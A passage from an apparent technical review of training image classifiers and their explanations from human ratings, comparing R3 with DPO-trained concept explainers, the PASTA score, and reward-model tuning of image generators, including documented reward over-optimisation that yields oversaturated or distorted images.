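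They had hoped to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Li and colleagues later hired their raters. In a pilot there, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds per question on one tree, and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds on another tree with longer paths. The median, however, was lower for the first tree, at 26.9 seconds compared with 30.3. Response times varied so much between people that a full search with groups of this size, which would have cost around $1,000, might still have been inconclusive. R3's raters probably varied less because they followed a rubric and reading speed doesn't affect a rating.

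The score also doesn't account for whether an answer is right, so a tree that people misread quickly would score well. This didn't matter much here because participants were more than 85% accurate.

Neural networks are harder because people can't follow one by hand. Lage and colleagues fit a small decision tree to the network's behaviour around each case, and people would make their predictions from that tree. The tree has to agree with the network on at least 90% of the sampled points nearby. They tested this on a dataset of forest types, but only with the automatic measures instead of people, so nobody has shown that the method works with human timings on a neural network.

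In the part that was tested with people, the explanation is the model itself, so it can't misrepresent the model. Timing also measures whether people can use an explanation, which is more informative than whether they like it.

### Choosing concepts that a listener can use

An explanation can also be a list of concepts, such as "yellow belly" or "black wing". The list can be accurate but still useless if it would fit most birds. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to choose items that help someone else work out what the classifier predicted.

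The classifier stays fixed while a second network, the speaker, turns its internal encoding of a photograph into a short list of claims, each marked true or false. A third network, the listener, receives only the list and has to predict the classifier's label. Teneggi and colleagues borrow this setup from a theory of how people talk. If one friend wears glasses and a hat and another wears only glasses, "my friend with glasses" is enough to pick out the second, because anyone who meant the first would have mentioned the hat.

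They rank candidate lists by two things. For a list u, a photograph x and a predicted label ŷ,

score(u) = fidelity(u, x) + α log P(ŷ | u).

P(ŷ | u) is the probability that the listener assigns to the classifier's label after receiving the list. α sets how much this probability counts, and it is 0.2 in the main experiments. Fidelity is the share of claims that are correct, except that a correct "no" counts for only 0.4. Without this discount, a speaker could fill its lists with things the bird doesn't have, because only about 30 of the 312 claims in the bird dataset are true of a typical photograph.

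Suppose list A has six correct positive claims that fit many species, and the listener gives the classifier's label a probability of 5%. List B has five correct positive claims and one wrong one, but the listener reaches 60%. Then

A: 1 + 0.2 × log 0.05 = 0.40

B: 0.83 + 0.2 × log 0.60 = 0.73

and B ranks higher, although one of its claims is false. With α at zero, A would win. Teneggi and colleagues' equations include the logarithm, but their sentence about how to rank pairs leaves it out. This matters, because without it A would score 1.01 and B 0.95, and the order would flip.

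"Fidelity" here measures whether the claims are true of the photograph, according to human annotations or another model. This differs from faithfulness, since a claim about a yellow belly can be correct even if the belly had no effect on the classifier's prediction. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest restricting the claims to concepts that affect the classifier's predictions.

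### Direct preference optimization

Ranking four lists for one photograph gives six pairs, each with a better and a worse list. RLHF would train a reward model on the pairs and then use reinforcement learning against it. Teneggi and colleagues instead use direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023), which merges these two stages.

Under RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, the best possible speaker has a known form:

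S(u) = S_ref(u) × exp(r(u)/β) / Z.

S(u) is the probability that the speaker produces list u, S_ref(u) is the same probability for the reference speaker, r(u) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(u) = β log( S(u) / S_ref(u) ) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both lists in a pair, so it cancels, and the speaker's probabilities can replace the reward model. Training then uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty for each pair, with β log(S/S_ref) as each list's reward.

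Before training, the speaker and the reference are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better list and halves that of the worse one, the rewards become 0.42 and −0.42 with β at 0.6, the value used in the experiments. The probability that the better list wins then rises to about 70%, and the penalty falls to 0.36.

The speaker and listener start out random and train in turns. In each round, the speaker produces four lists per photograph, the current listener helps rank them, and DPO updates the speaker with the previous round's speaker as the reference. The updated speaker then produces eight lists per photograph, and the listener trains to predict the classifier's label from them.

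Training two networks together like this could lead them to develop a private code, in which a certain claim signals a certain species whether or not it fits the photograph. The fidelity term only partly discourages this. Teneggi and colleagues found that lists for the same species became more alike than the human annotations of those photographs, and they say that constant explanations for each label may be one way for the two networks to cooperate. The lists may therefore describe the species the classifier named more than the bird in the photograph.

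The table shows how often the listener recovered the classifier's label on photographs or X-rays outside the training set. A "literal" speaker is one trained with α set to zero. V-IP is an earlier method that picks one claim at a time.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Claims per list | V-IP | Literal speaker | Speaker with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 6 | 26.17% | 13.49% | 52.76% |
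| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 300 | 12 | 51.05% | 33.72% | 67.10% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 2 | 4 | not tested | 84.62% | 98.72% |

Among 200 species, six well-chosen claims recover the classifier's answer about half the time, four times as often as six claims chosen only for being correct. V-IP does better when the lists are longer, which for the birds means more than 6 claims according to the main text, or more than 12 according to the appendix.

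The X-ray result is the easiest to achieve, though it looks the most impressive. There are only two labels (signs of lung opacity or none), so a listener that guesses would be right half the time, and the test set is small, with 234 scans. The literal speaker's claims were also more accurate on these X-rays, so some of the gain came from making individual claims less accurate.

### Simulated doctors and human birdwatchers

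Teneggi and colleagues want explanations to suit their audience, so that a doctor gets clinical terms and a patient gets everyday ones. They simulated both with neural listeners. They made the simulated patient less certain whenever a list contained clinical terms. To do this, they divided the listener's raw scores for the labels by a number that grows as the list's mix of topics moves away from the preferred mix. For example, raw scores of 3 and 1 give the first label a probability of 88%. Dividing both scores by 4 lowers it to 62%, and the list drops in the ranking.

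The speaker learned these preferences from the ranked pairs alone. Its lists moved towards the preferred topics on every dataset tested, and listener accuracy didn't fall. No doctor or patient took part, and all the preferences used in training came from the formula and the listener networks. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can train an explainer to follow a preference, but not that any person holds that preference.

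Human participants were involved only at the end, when Teneggi and colleagues recruited 40 people through the online recruitment service Prolific. They showed them example photographs of five bird species, labelled Bird A to Bird E. The participants then had to identify birds from lists of claims without seeing the photographs. The lists came from a random speaker, V-IP, the literal speaker, the speaker with α = 0.2, and a "topic" version of that speaker, which favours claims about the head, colours and patterns because most people find bills and tails hard to judge.

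Overall, people did better with the lists from the two speakers that had trained with a listener, and best with the topic version. The results for single species vary a lot.

| Species | Literal speaker | Speaker with α = 0.2 | Topic speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | 60% | 36% |

Both birds are yellow. The literal speaker's list for the goldfinch omits yellow, which explains why people did worse than the 20% they would get by guessing. The topic speaker includes the black wings and black forehead that set the goldfinch apart. For the warbler, the topic speaker leaves out the bill, which happened to be useful. Each figure is based on about 32 answers, so its standard error can be as large as 9 percentage points and the warbler differences are uncertain.

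With the same kind of list, the listener network was right about the goldfinch 100% of the time and people were right 52% of the time. Teneggi and colleagues chose these species because their listeners did well on them, so people may do even worse on the rest. This gap is a strong reason to collect preferences from people, as Teneggi and colleagues also conclude. Their method would work with human rankings without any change, because DPO needs only the preference pairs.

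### A learned score for heat maps and concepts

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest collection of human ratings in this area. Its system, PASTA, covers 1,000 images from four datasets and 20 explanation methods, 14 that produce heat maps and 6 that produce weighted lists of concepts. Five people rated each of 21,100 explanations on six questions, for a total of 633,000 ratings, about 150 times as many as R3 used.

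Raters answer each question on a scale of 1 to 5. They rate whether the explanation matches how they would explain the label, whether they trust it, whether it is easy to understand, and whether people from different backgrounds could understand it. The last two questions are about how much the explanation changes when the image does. Kazmierczak and colleagues had a psychologist help design the procedure, trained the 24 raters and met with them weekly. All the raters were based in India and aged 19 to 37, so the answers about different backgrounds come from quite a narrow group.

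Raters tended to prefer heat maps to lists of concepts. They also gave higher ratings to explanations of ResNet-50, an older network, than to those of newer ones. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest this is because researchers developed many explanation methods on ResNet-50.

The PASTA score is a network that predicts these ratings, much like R3's reward model. A pretrained model that handles both images and text encodes the explanation, either as a photograph with the heat map on top or as a sentence listing the concepts. A small network then turns the encoding and the predicted label into a rating. Because heat maps and sentences are encoded in the same form, the score can compare them, which R3's reward model can't do. The score also trains directly on the ratings, and its loss penalizes both the size of the errors and mistakes in how the explanations are ordered.

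Its predictions are much weaker than R3's. For whether an explanation matches the rater's own, the better versions have a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the most common human rating, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. That is roughly equivalent to putting two pairs in three in the right order, compared with nine in ten for R3's reward model. For how easy the explanation is to understand, the correlation is at most 0.25. A randomly chosen rater has a correlation of 0.84 with the most common rating on the first question, but that figure is inflated because each rater's answer also helps decide which rating is most common.

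PASTA's test was much harder, which probably explains most of the difference. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data, whereas R3's training and test heat maps all came from the same ProtoPNet. R3 also left out pairs with similar ratings and gave its raters a rule to follow. A question such as "can the explanation be trusted?" has no such rule, and the results suggest that a network needs far more than 700 examples to learn what people mean by it.

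Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the PASTA score with an independent benchmark that measures how far the maps from three heat map methods are from maps that imitate human attention. They report that the rankings are consistent. Both rank guided backpropagation last by a wide margin. However, the benchmark ranks RISE clearly ahead of Grad-CAM, while the PASTA score ranks Grad-CAM marginally ahead, at 3.150 against 3.113.

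They never use the score to train a classifier, though they suggest it as future work. In one application, they instead use it to choose explanations. The program computes many for each image and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. That explanation came from a method called FullGrad nearly half the time.

In another, they changed RISE, which hides random parts of an image and weights each mask by how confident the classifier remains. The new weight is

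λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's confidence.

A small λ made the heat maps slightly more precise. When λ was 1, the classifier had no influence, and the heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas and missed relevant ones. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such an explanation would match human preferences without reflecting the model's behaviour.

The score favoured large heat maps, but the best-scoring ones didn't consistently cover the whole object. This is some evidence that an outline of the object can't fully replace ratings, although the scores came from a network imitating the raters, not from the raters.

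### Training on ratings since 2025

A search of a large preprint archive, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no method besides R3 that updates an image classifier using people's ratings of its explanations. The search didn't cover journals separately, so it may have missed one. Each of the closest methods lacks either the human ratings, the images, or the update to the classifier.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, use human ratings to decide when a model should leave a case to a person. Their data are tables, such as loan applications, and the explanations show how much each entry contributed to the decision. They left the predictor and the explanation method unchanged and trained a separate classifier, which they call a rejector, to estimate the quality of an explanation. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system withholds both the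 explanation and the prediction.

Stradiotti and colleagues count an explanation as good only if it is plausible to people, faithful to the model and stable across repeated runs. This is stricter than R3, which relies on human ratings alone. They collected 1,050 explanations with five human annotations each, but in their main tests on five existing datasets they simulated the human judgements from lists of relevant features.

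In those tests, the rejector ranked a good explanation above a bad one between 67% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. On census data the figure was 94%, compared with 58% for a version of the PASTA score adapted to tables. Part of that lead exists because the rejector receives the same measurements of faithfulness and stability that help decide which explanations count as good.

The closest work on concepts is *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, such as the colour of a beak, and then uses only those concepts to predict the label. Training it requires a correct annotation for every concept in every image, but people make mistakes. Penaloza and colleagues therefore replace the usual loss with one based on DPO. The model samples a set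 of concepts for an image, and the loss treats the dataset's annotation as preferable to the sample, without assuming that the annotation is right. If the sample matches the annotation, the loss leaves the model unchanged.

This method does update an image classifier, and Penaloza and colleagues report better results than with the usual loss on three datasets, with and without added errors. But no one was asked to compare two sets of concepts. The method assumes a preference for the existing annotations, which are labels, not ratings.

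*RewardExplainer* (2026) also trains an explainer on preferences that don't come from people. It explains why a language reward model scored one answer above another, then edits the answers to test the explanation. The explainer learns from how the reward model's scores change after those edits.

Researchers have also studied what people want from counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) had 206 people rate such explanations for overall satisfaction and on seven criteria, including feasibility and trust. Complexity seemed independent of the other criteria, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily less satisfying. In *Designing User-Centric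 Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) used user studies to model how people choose between counterfactuals. Both papers deal with tabular data. The search found no method that trains on human ratings of counterfactual images.

Human ratings of saliency maps have mostly been used for evaluation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps from three versions of an image classifier for sufficiency and trust, without knowing which version produced which map. The ratings were collected after training and had no effect on it. Fel describes a network trained with a loss from optimal transport theory, without any data on where people look. Its saliency maps were closer to human attention than those of a network trained specifically to match it.

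The table places R3 beside the methods that turn some kind of preference into a score or an update.

| Work | What is judged | Who or what judges | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (R3) | Heat maps of prototypes | Six paid raters per heat map | The classifier |
| Lage and colleagues | Decision trees | Machine learning researchers, by response time | Which model the researchers choose |
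| Teneggi and colleagues | Lists of concepts | Listener networks; 40 people test the result | The explainer |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues (PASTA) | Heat maps and lists of concepts | 24 trained raters | Nothing in the classifier; the score can select or adjust explanations |
| Stradiotti and colleagues | Importance scores for table entries | People and automatic measures | A filter that withholds predictions |
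| Penaloza and colleagues | Sets of concepts | Existing annotations, assumed to be preferable | The classifier |
| *RewardExplainer* | Explanations of a reward model | The reward model's reaction to edited answers | The explainer |

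## What has human feedback done for image models when people judge images rather than explanations?

Researchers have used human judgements far more often to train networks that make or recognise images than to train explanations. This work uses much more data and much stronger optimisation than R3, and its failures are better documented.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, trained an image generator on images that people had marked good or bad, and their update inspired R3's reweighing. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, improved object detectors and other vision models with reinforcement learning, but computed the rewards with formulas instead of using human ratings. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction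 levels*, taught image networks which objects people find similar. All three leave out at least one stage of RLHF. Image generators trained since 2025 often go through every stage, usually with a reward model that other researchers built from human choices.

| Work | Human judgements | Model of the judgements | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (R3) | 4,200 ratings of heat maps | Reward model | No |
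| Lee and colleagues | Good or bad labels on 27,528 images | Reward model | No |
| Recent image generators | Large existing sets of choices between images | Usually a ready-made reward model | Usually |
| Pinto and colleagues | None | None; a formula gives the reward | Yes |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | 4.7 million odd-one-out choices | Teacher network that imitates the choices | No |

### Rewarding images that match the prompt

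Image generators often get part of a request wrong. Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate 27,528 images from about 2,700 prompts, such as "two green dogs on the table", that specified a number, a colour or a background. Two people marked each image as a good or bad match for its prompt, or skipped it. Raters judged 70% of the images good when the prompt specified only a colour, but 34% when it specified a number of objects.

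Their reward model takes a prompt and an image and predicts the label as a number between 0 and 1. In a second training task, if people marked an image good for "red dog", the model has to pick that prompt out of a list that includes "blue dog" and "green dog". Unlike R3's pairing of ratings, this adds information without more labelling, because an image that fits "red dog" does not fit the other prompts. On prompts with objects it had not seen in training, the reward model agreed with people's preferences about 80% of the time, more often than a standard automatic measure of how well an image fits a text.

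The update is called reward-weighted likelihood. If r is the reward of an image and p is the probability that the generator gives to that image for its prompt, the loss is

average of −r log p over generated images + β × average of −log p over original training images.

If one image of two green dogs has a reward of 0.9 and another has 0.1, raising log p by the same small amount lowers the loss nine times as much for the first image as for the second. The generator therefore learns mostly by imitating its own best images. Because rewards are never negative, the loss gives bad images less weight but doesn't push the generator away from them. The second term keeps training the generator on ordinary pictures, and β sets the weight of that term.

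R3's reweighing has the same structure, but uses a prototype's closeness to a patch in place of log p. Lee and colleagues score images that already exist, so their rewards can't go out of date during training as R3's can.

Lee and colleagues showed nine raters two anonymous sets of images for each of 120 prompts, one from the original generator and one from the tuned generator. For half of the prompts, at least seven raters thought the tuned generator matched the prompt better. Image quality suffered a little, with at least seven raters preferring the original's quality for 15% of the prompts and the tuned generator's for 10%. On prompts with objects from the training set, the average vote on quality favoured the tuned generator, though votes varied a lot, so most of the loss in quality probably occurred on new objects.

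The next table shows the trade-off more clearly. FID measures how much generated images, as a group, differ from real photographs, and lower is better.

| Generator | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Tuned on labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With 16,000 unlabelled images added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| With original training images added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

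Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding the extra data reversed most of that increase without lowering the reward. R3's retraining has a similar purpose, since it returns to the ordinary training data after the rewards have changed the prototypes.

Lee and colleagues also tested filtering images without tuning the generator. They generated 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest rewards. Compared with four random images, at least seven raters preferred these for matching the prompt in 46% of cases, with no loss of quality. Against this filter, the tuned generator won on matching for 20% of prompts and lost for 10%, but on quality it won for only 3% and lost for 20%. Filtering requires generating four times as many images, but it gets much of the benefit without retraining. R3's reselection is also a filter, which is some reason to expect it to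 be fairly safe, though R3 puts the accepted patch into the network, where it can still disrupt the classifier.

Some of the tuned model's images had oversaturated colours or duplicate objects, and its images for the same prompt became more alike. Lee and colleagues had mainly asked raters how well images matched the prompt, and they suggest telling raters to look for more kinds of fault. R3's raters could likewise judge whether a species' ten prototypes cover different parts of the bird.

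### When the reward rises and the images get worse

Lee and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to produce better generators than their weighted loss. Reinforcement learning has since become common, often in a form called GRPO. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average images more likely and the others less likely. GRPO measures how far each image's score is from the group average, relative to the spread of scores in the group.

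*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a problem with normalizing scores within a group of images. If four images score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, the best one is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the same is true if they score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Training pushes the generator equally hard in both cases, although the differences in the first may be noise. In the paper's experiments, the score from HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences, kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated at about training step 160. R3 avoids this particular problem because it uses the rewards without normalizing them.

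Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, happens when a system scores higher on an imperfect measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* by training the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and tracking other scores. When the reward was a human preference score (HPS), HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the images matched their prompts less well. When the reward came from an object detector, the objects became easier to detect, but aesthetic and preference scores fell. Combining the two rewards helped only partly. Every reward they tried also led to structural faults such as extra limbs and distorted tennis rackets.

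The next table shows the scores that an AI judge, GPT-4o, gave two sizes of Janus-Pro. "Artefact reward" is a second reward that Hong, Kao and colleagues built, using about 200 example images, to penalise structural faults.

| Generator | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Smaller, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Smaller, HPS and artefact reward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
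| Larger, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Larger, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Larger, HPS and artefact reward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

The preference reward improved the weaker generator on all three scores. The stronger generator improved on aesthetics but scored worse on the other two, perhaps because it had less room to improve before it started exploiting the reward. A reward model that improves a weak system may therefore harm a stronger one. R3 could have the same problem with better prototype networks, where its gains were already smaller.

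Hong, Kao and colleagues then tested eight existing reward models directly on 202 pairs of images they had collected. Each pair was for the same prompt, with one clean image and one with visible faults. Counting a tie as half, the models preferred the clean image between 39% and 68% of the time. HPS did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the artefact reward did so 80% of the time. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS gave 0.280 to the clean image and 0.299 to the faulty one.

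Reward models do somewhat better on ordinary preferences. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports accuracies between 54% and 67% for several of them on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images. R3's reward model gets 90%, though on an easier test. That is still encouraging, because a more accurate reward model leaves fewer mistakes for the image model to exploit.

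Loss of variety is harder to see, because each image may look fine. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that generators trained for human preference converge on a narrow range of faces, styles, layouts and lighting. Their test for this has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of the four aspects. They attribute the problem to the reward model's biases. In one example, a prompt for a minimalist picture produced a glossy, overworked one, which a person marked down but the reward model scored highly. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward model's score. Their method learns a similar correction automatically and applies it to the reward throughout training.

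The equivalent in R3 would be ten prototypes with high rewards that all match a bird's head. In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) multiplies the advantage of an image that scores above average by the image's distance from the most similar image in the group. An advantage of 1.0 shrinks to 0.1 if a near-copy is only 0.1 away. R3 might be able to treat candidate patches the same way, using their distance from the species' other prototypes.

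A reward computed from a formula isn't safer than one based on human preference. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), preference rewards tended to produce recurring styles and colours, but rewards that check for the requested objects usually failed more severely, with missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. Adding a preference reward to the object check brought back richer scenes. A similar problem could arise if masks replaced R3's ratings. A program that measures only overlap would give a full score to a heat map that covers a single feather, and a strong optimiser might learn to produce such maps.

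The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that training with DPO on pairs chosen by an aesthetic score sharply lowered a score for how well images match their prompts.

Reward training can still work well until the generator over-optimises for the reward. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), a generator's average score on the reward it trained on rose from −0.94 to 5.06. Two outside AI judges also rated its images higher on average than those of a generator trained on a rival reward, one by 7.41 to 7.18 and the other by 7.02 to 6.61. But the paper also mentions pronounced over-optimisation later in training. In *GDRO* (2026), every reward-trained version of the generator FLUX.1 that the researchers tested scored below the untuned one on coherence and style, and the versions with the highest rewards tended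 to drop the most.

The simplest defence is to stop training early, as *DiT-Air* (2025) did after HPSv2 gave very high scores to some poor images. Other methods add more rewards or penalise the generator for moving away from its starting point. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists many such methods, including one that its developers tested with 10,000 human evaluations. *PAST* (August 2026) still called the problem unresolved.

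Most of this evidence is limited because the judges are usually other networks, which may miss the same flaws as the reward model, or the researchers themselves looking at sample images. Human tests are often small, and the one in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) covers 30 prompts. The oversaturation and extra limbs are too obvious to doubt, but it is less certain how much ordinary viewers mind the subtler losses.

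These generators train against their rewards for hundreds or thousands of steps, while R3 makes a single light update, so R3 is much less prone to over-optimisation. Running R3 repeatedly with the same reward model would remove much of that protection.

### Tuning vision models on a computed score

Object detectors draw boxes around the objects in a photograph. Researchers usually train them to imitate boxes that people drew, but judge them on other measures, such as the share of objects found. Pinto and colleagues first trained models by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to raise a score close to the measure used to judge them.

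Their method, REINFORCE, has the model produce two outputs for the same photograph. If the first scores 5 and the second 3, training raises the log-probability of the first output with a weight of 5 − 3, or 2. If the scores were reversed, the weight would be −2 and the first output would become less likely. The update is close to the weighted likelihood of Lee and colleagues, except that the weight can be negative and the model keeps producing new outputs to score.

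For object detection, one reward was the number of objects found minus 0.3 for each duplicate box, so a model that finds four objects and draws two duplicate boxes scores 3.4.

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | Average recall | 54.4% | 68.4% |
| Finding and ranking objects | Mean average precision | 39.2% | 54.3% |
| Labelling every pixel | Panoptic quality | 43.1% | 46.1% |
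| Describing images in words | CIDEr (similarity to human captions) | 120.0 | 134.5 |

These are large gains. A comparable earlier detector that relied on many hand-designed tricks reached a mean average precision of 47.1%. Pinto and colleagues checked two tasks, detection and pixel labelling, and saw no significant divergence between the reward and the final measure during training. This fits the idea that over-optimisation comes from the gap between the reward and the real goal, since here the two were almost the same by design.

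Their fourth kind of task, colouring black-and-white photographs, had a less exact reward. It multiplied the share of vividly coloured pixels by a measure of how evenly the image spreads its colours over seven hues. After 1,000 steps, the vivid share had risen from 0.46 to 0.97 and the spread from 1.03 to 1.84. If the measure uses natural logarithms, the highest possible spread is 1.95, so the average image had nearly equal amounts of all seven hues, which is rare in real photographs. Pinto and colleagues show examples of the more colourful results, but the reward doesn't measure whether the colours are right, and they don't report asking people to judge that.

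They point out that the reward could come from people, because the method needs only a number for each output. But tuning the pixel-labelling model took 7.7 million scores (30,000 steps, with 128 photographs per step and two outputs per photograph). At five seconds per score, people would need more than 10,000 hours, so in practice a reward model would have to score the outputs instead.

A computed score works well when it closely matches the goal, and that finding should carry over to explanations. For heat maps, how closely a score matches depends on whether the goal is only to keep the highlighted area on the bird. REINFORCE would not carry over directly, because it requires a model that produces varied outputs, which a ProtoPNet doesn't.

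### Teaching networks which things people find similar

In the nearest parallel to RLHF for image recognition, people judge pictures rather than a model's output. Muttenthaler and colleagues started from 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who were asked which of three pictures was the odd one out. Choosing one picture implies that the other two are the most alike. The pictures showed 1,854 everyday objects.

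The first step is to build a teacher that answers as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues took SigLIP, a large network trained on images with captions, and learned a linear transformation of the numbers with which it encodes an image. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their transformed encodings. If the three pairs in a triplet have similarities S₁, S₂ and S₃, the probability that the first pair is the most alike is

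e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂ + e^S₃).

Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to three. The teacher is trained to match three probabilities that a separate statistical model estimated from the human answers, so the teacher learns how divided people are as well as what they choose.

The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Random guessing would give 33.3%, and the highest possible score is about 66.7% because people disagree with one another.

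Next, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the teacher to label far more images than people could. They used it to sort about 1.3 million photographs into 500 clusters, drew 10 million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They then trained other image networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, because there is no reward to maximise and the students don't generate anything for the teacher to score.

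The students became much more like people, especially in broad distinctions. On new triplets of very different things, their agreement with the majority answer rose from 36–57% to 66–69%, compared with 62% for a typical person. In one of the original networks, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, lizards were closer to other animals.

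The students also got better at tasks that had nothing to do with similarity:

- With a single labelled photograph per class to learn from, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. One network's accuracy on a set of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold.
- On four tests in which the test images come from different subgroups than the training images, every type of network improved.
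- On a set of natural photographs that tend to fool image networks but not people, every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Eight of the 40 one-photograph results didn't improve. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that people's judgements vary between cultures and contain mistakes, and that matching them perfectly may not be desirable in a technical system.

Two of these findings seem likely to hold for explanations. One model of human judgement can be used with many networks, as R3's reward model is. The gains may also be largest on unfamiliar images, because a network that groups lizards with plants by their background has a similar fault to a prototype that responds to water. Li and colleagues tested R3 on photographs from the same collections it trained on, where the ducks are still mostly on water and a background prototype does little harm. Their reported accuracy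 gains of a point or two could therefore understate R3's benefit on unfamiliar images, such as a duck on a lawn.

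## Does a higher reward mean a more truthful explanation?

R3's reward model scores only a heat map over a photograph, so two classifiers that produce the same heat map get the same reward, even if only one relied on the highlighted area. Whether the heat map people prefer is also more faithful depends on how the network produced it.

### What R3's scores can confirm

Because Li and colleagues use the same reward model to choose and evaluate R3's prototypes, the reward model's errors probably make the results look better than they are. Suppose people would give every candidate patch for some species the equivalent of a 0.40 reward, and the reward model's averages are up to 0.05 too high or too low. R3's acceptance threshold for VGG-19 is 0.43, so it would accept only patches whose averages are more than 0.03 too high. The average reward would go up, although people would like the new prototypes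 no better than the rejected patches.

Li's team measured the reward on test photographs, which removes some of this inflation. If the reward model overrated a patch because of one odd training photograph, the mistake won't recur on new photographs. But a general bias, such as a tendency to overrate large heat maps, will recur.

Raters could easily introduce such a bias. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether saliency maps were well aligned with the objects in photographs. People were more likely to accept maps that spread beyond the object than maps that covered too little of it. They were also more likely to accept maps with sharp edges between high and low values, and their answers depended on whether the map was a heat map, a set of contour lines or a plain mask. R3's rubric should penalize a heat map that spreads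 beyond the bird, but its raters estimate the overlap by eye and may be just as lenient.

The gain in activation precision makes it quite likely that the heat maps moved onto the birds, but this measure is too similar to the rubric to reveal a problem with the rubric.

New raters could check the rest with little work. Having six raters judge each of 200 heat maps, half from before R3 and half from after, would take 1,200 judgements, or a little over three hours in total at ten seconds each. Li and colleagues don't report a check like this, or any test in which people use the explanations for a task.

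For the inconsistent and duplicate prototypes that remain after R3, they suggest training a more varied set of reward models, possibly combined in an ensemble. They also expect some noise from individual raters' judgement.

Raters may penalise cues that help the classifier. To address this, Li and colleagues suggest that future prototype networks could counter a biased reward model, but they don't explain how. One simple way would be to measure how much accuracy the classifier loses without a prototype before R3 replaces it. This would be useful because removing one poor-looking prototype from Donnelly and colleagues' skin-lesion network made it much less accurate.

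### Heat maps in the wrong place

R3's raters assume that the warm area of a heat map is the area that produced the match. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the stretched map, but a cell's values can depend on a much larger part of the photograph, possibly all of it in a deep network.

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the stretched maps by removing the pixels that each map marked as most important, up to 2% of the photograph. They then measured how much of the prototype's similarity score remained. If the map is right, the score should fall sharply.

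They compared the standard heat maps with maps from prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the similarity score back through the network's layers to find the pixels responsible. They also used the bird masks in CUB-200-2011 to count prototypes that appeared to be on the background, meaning less than 5% of the highlighted pixels were on the bird. They ran both tests on ProtoPNet and on ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

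| Network | Similarity left, standard map | Similarity left, PRP | Prototypes on background, standard map | Prototypes on background, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 41.0% | 38.5% | 15.4% | 10.0% |
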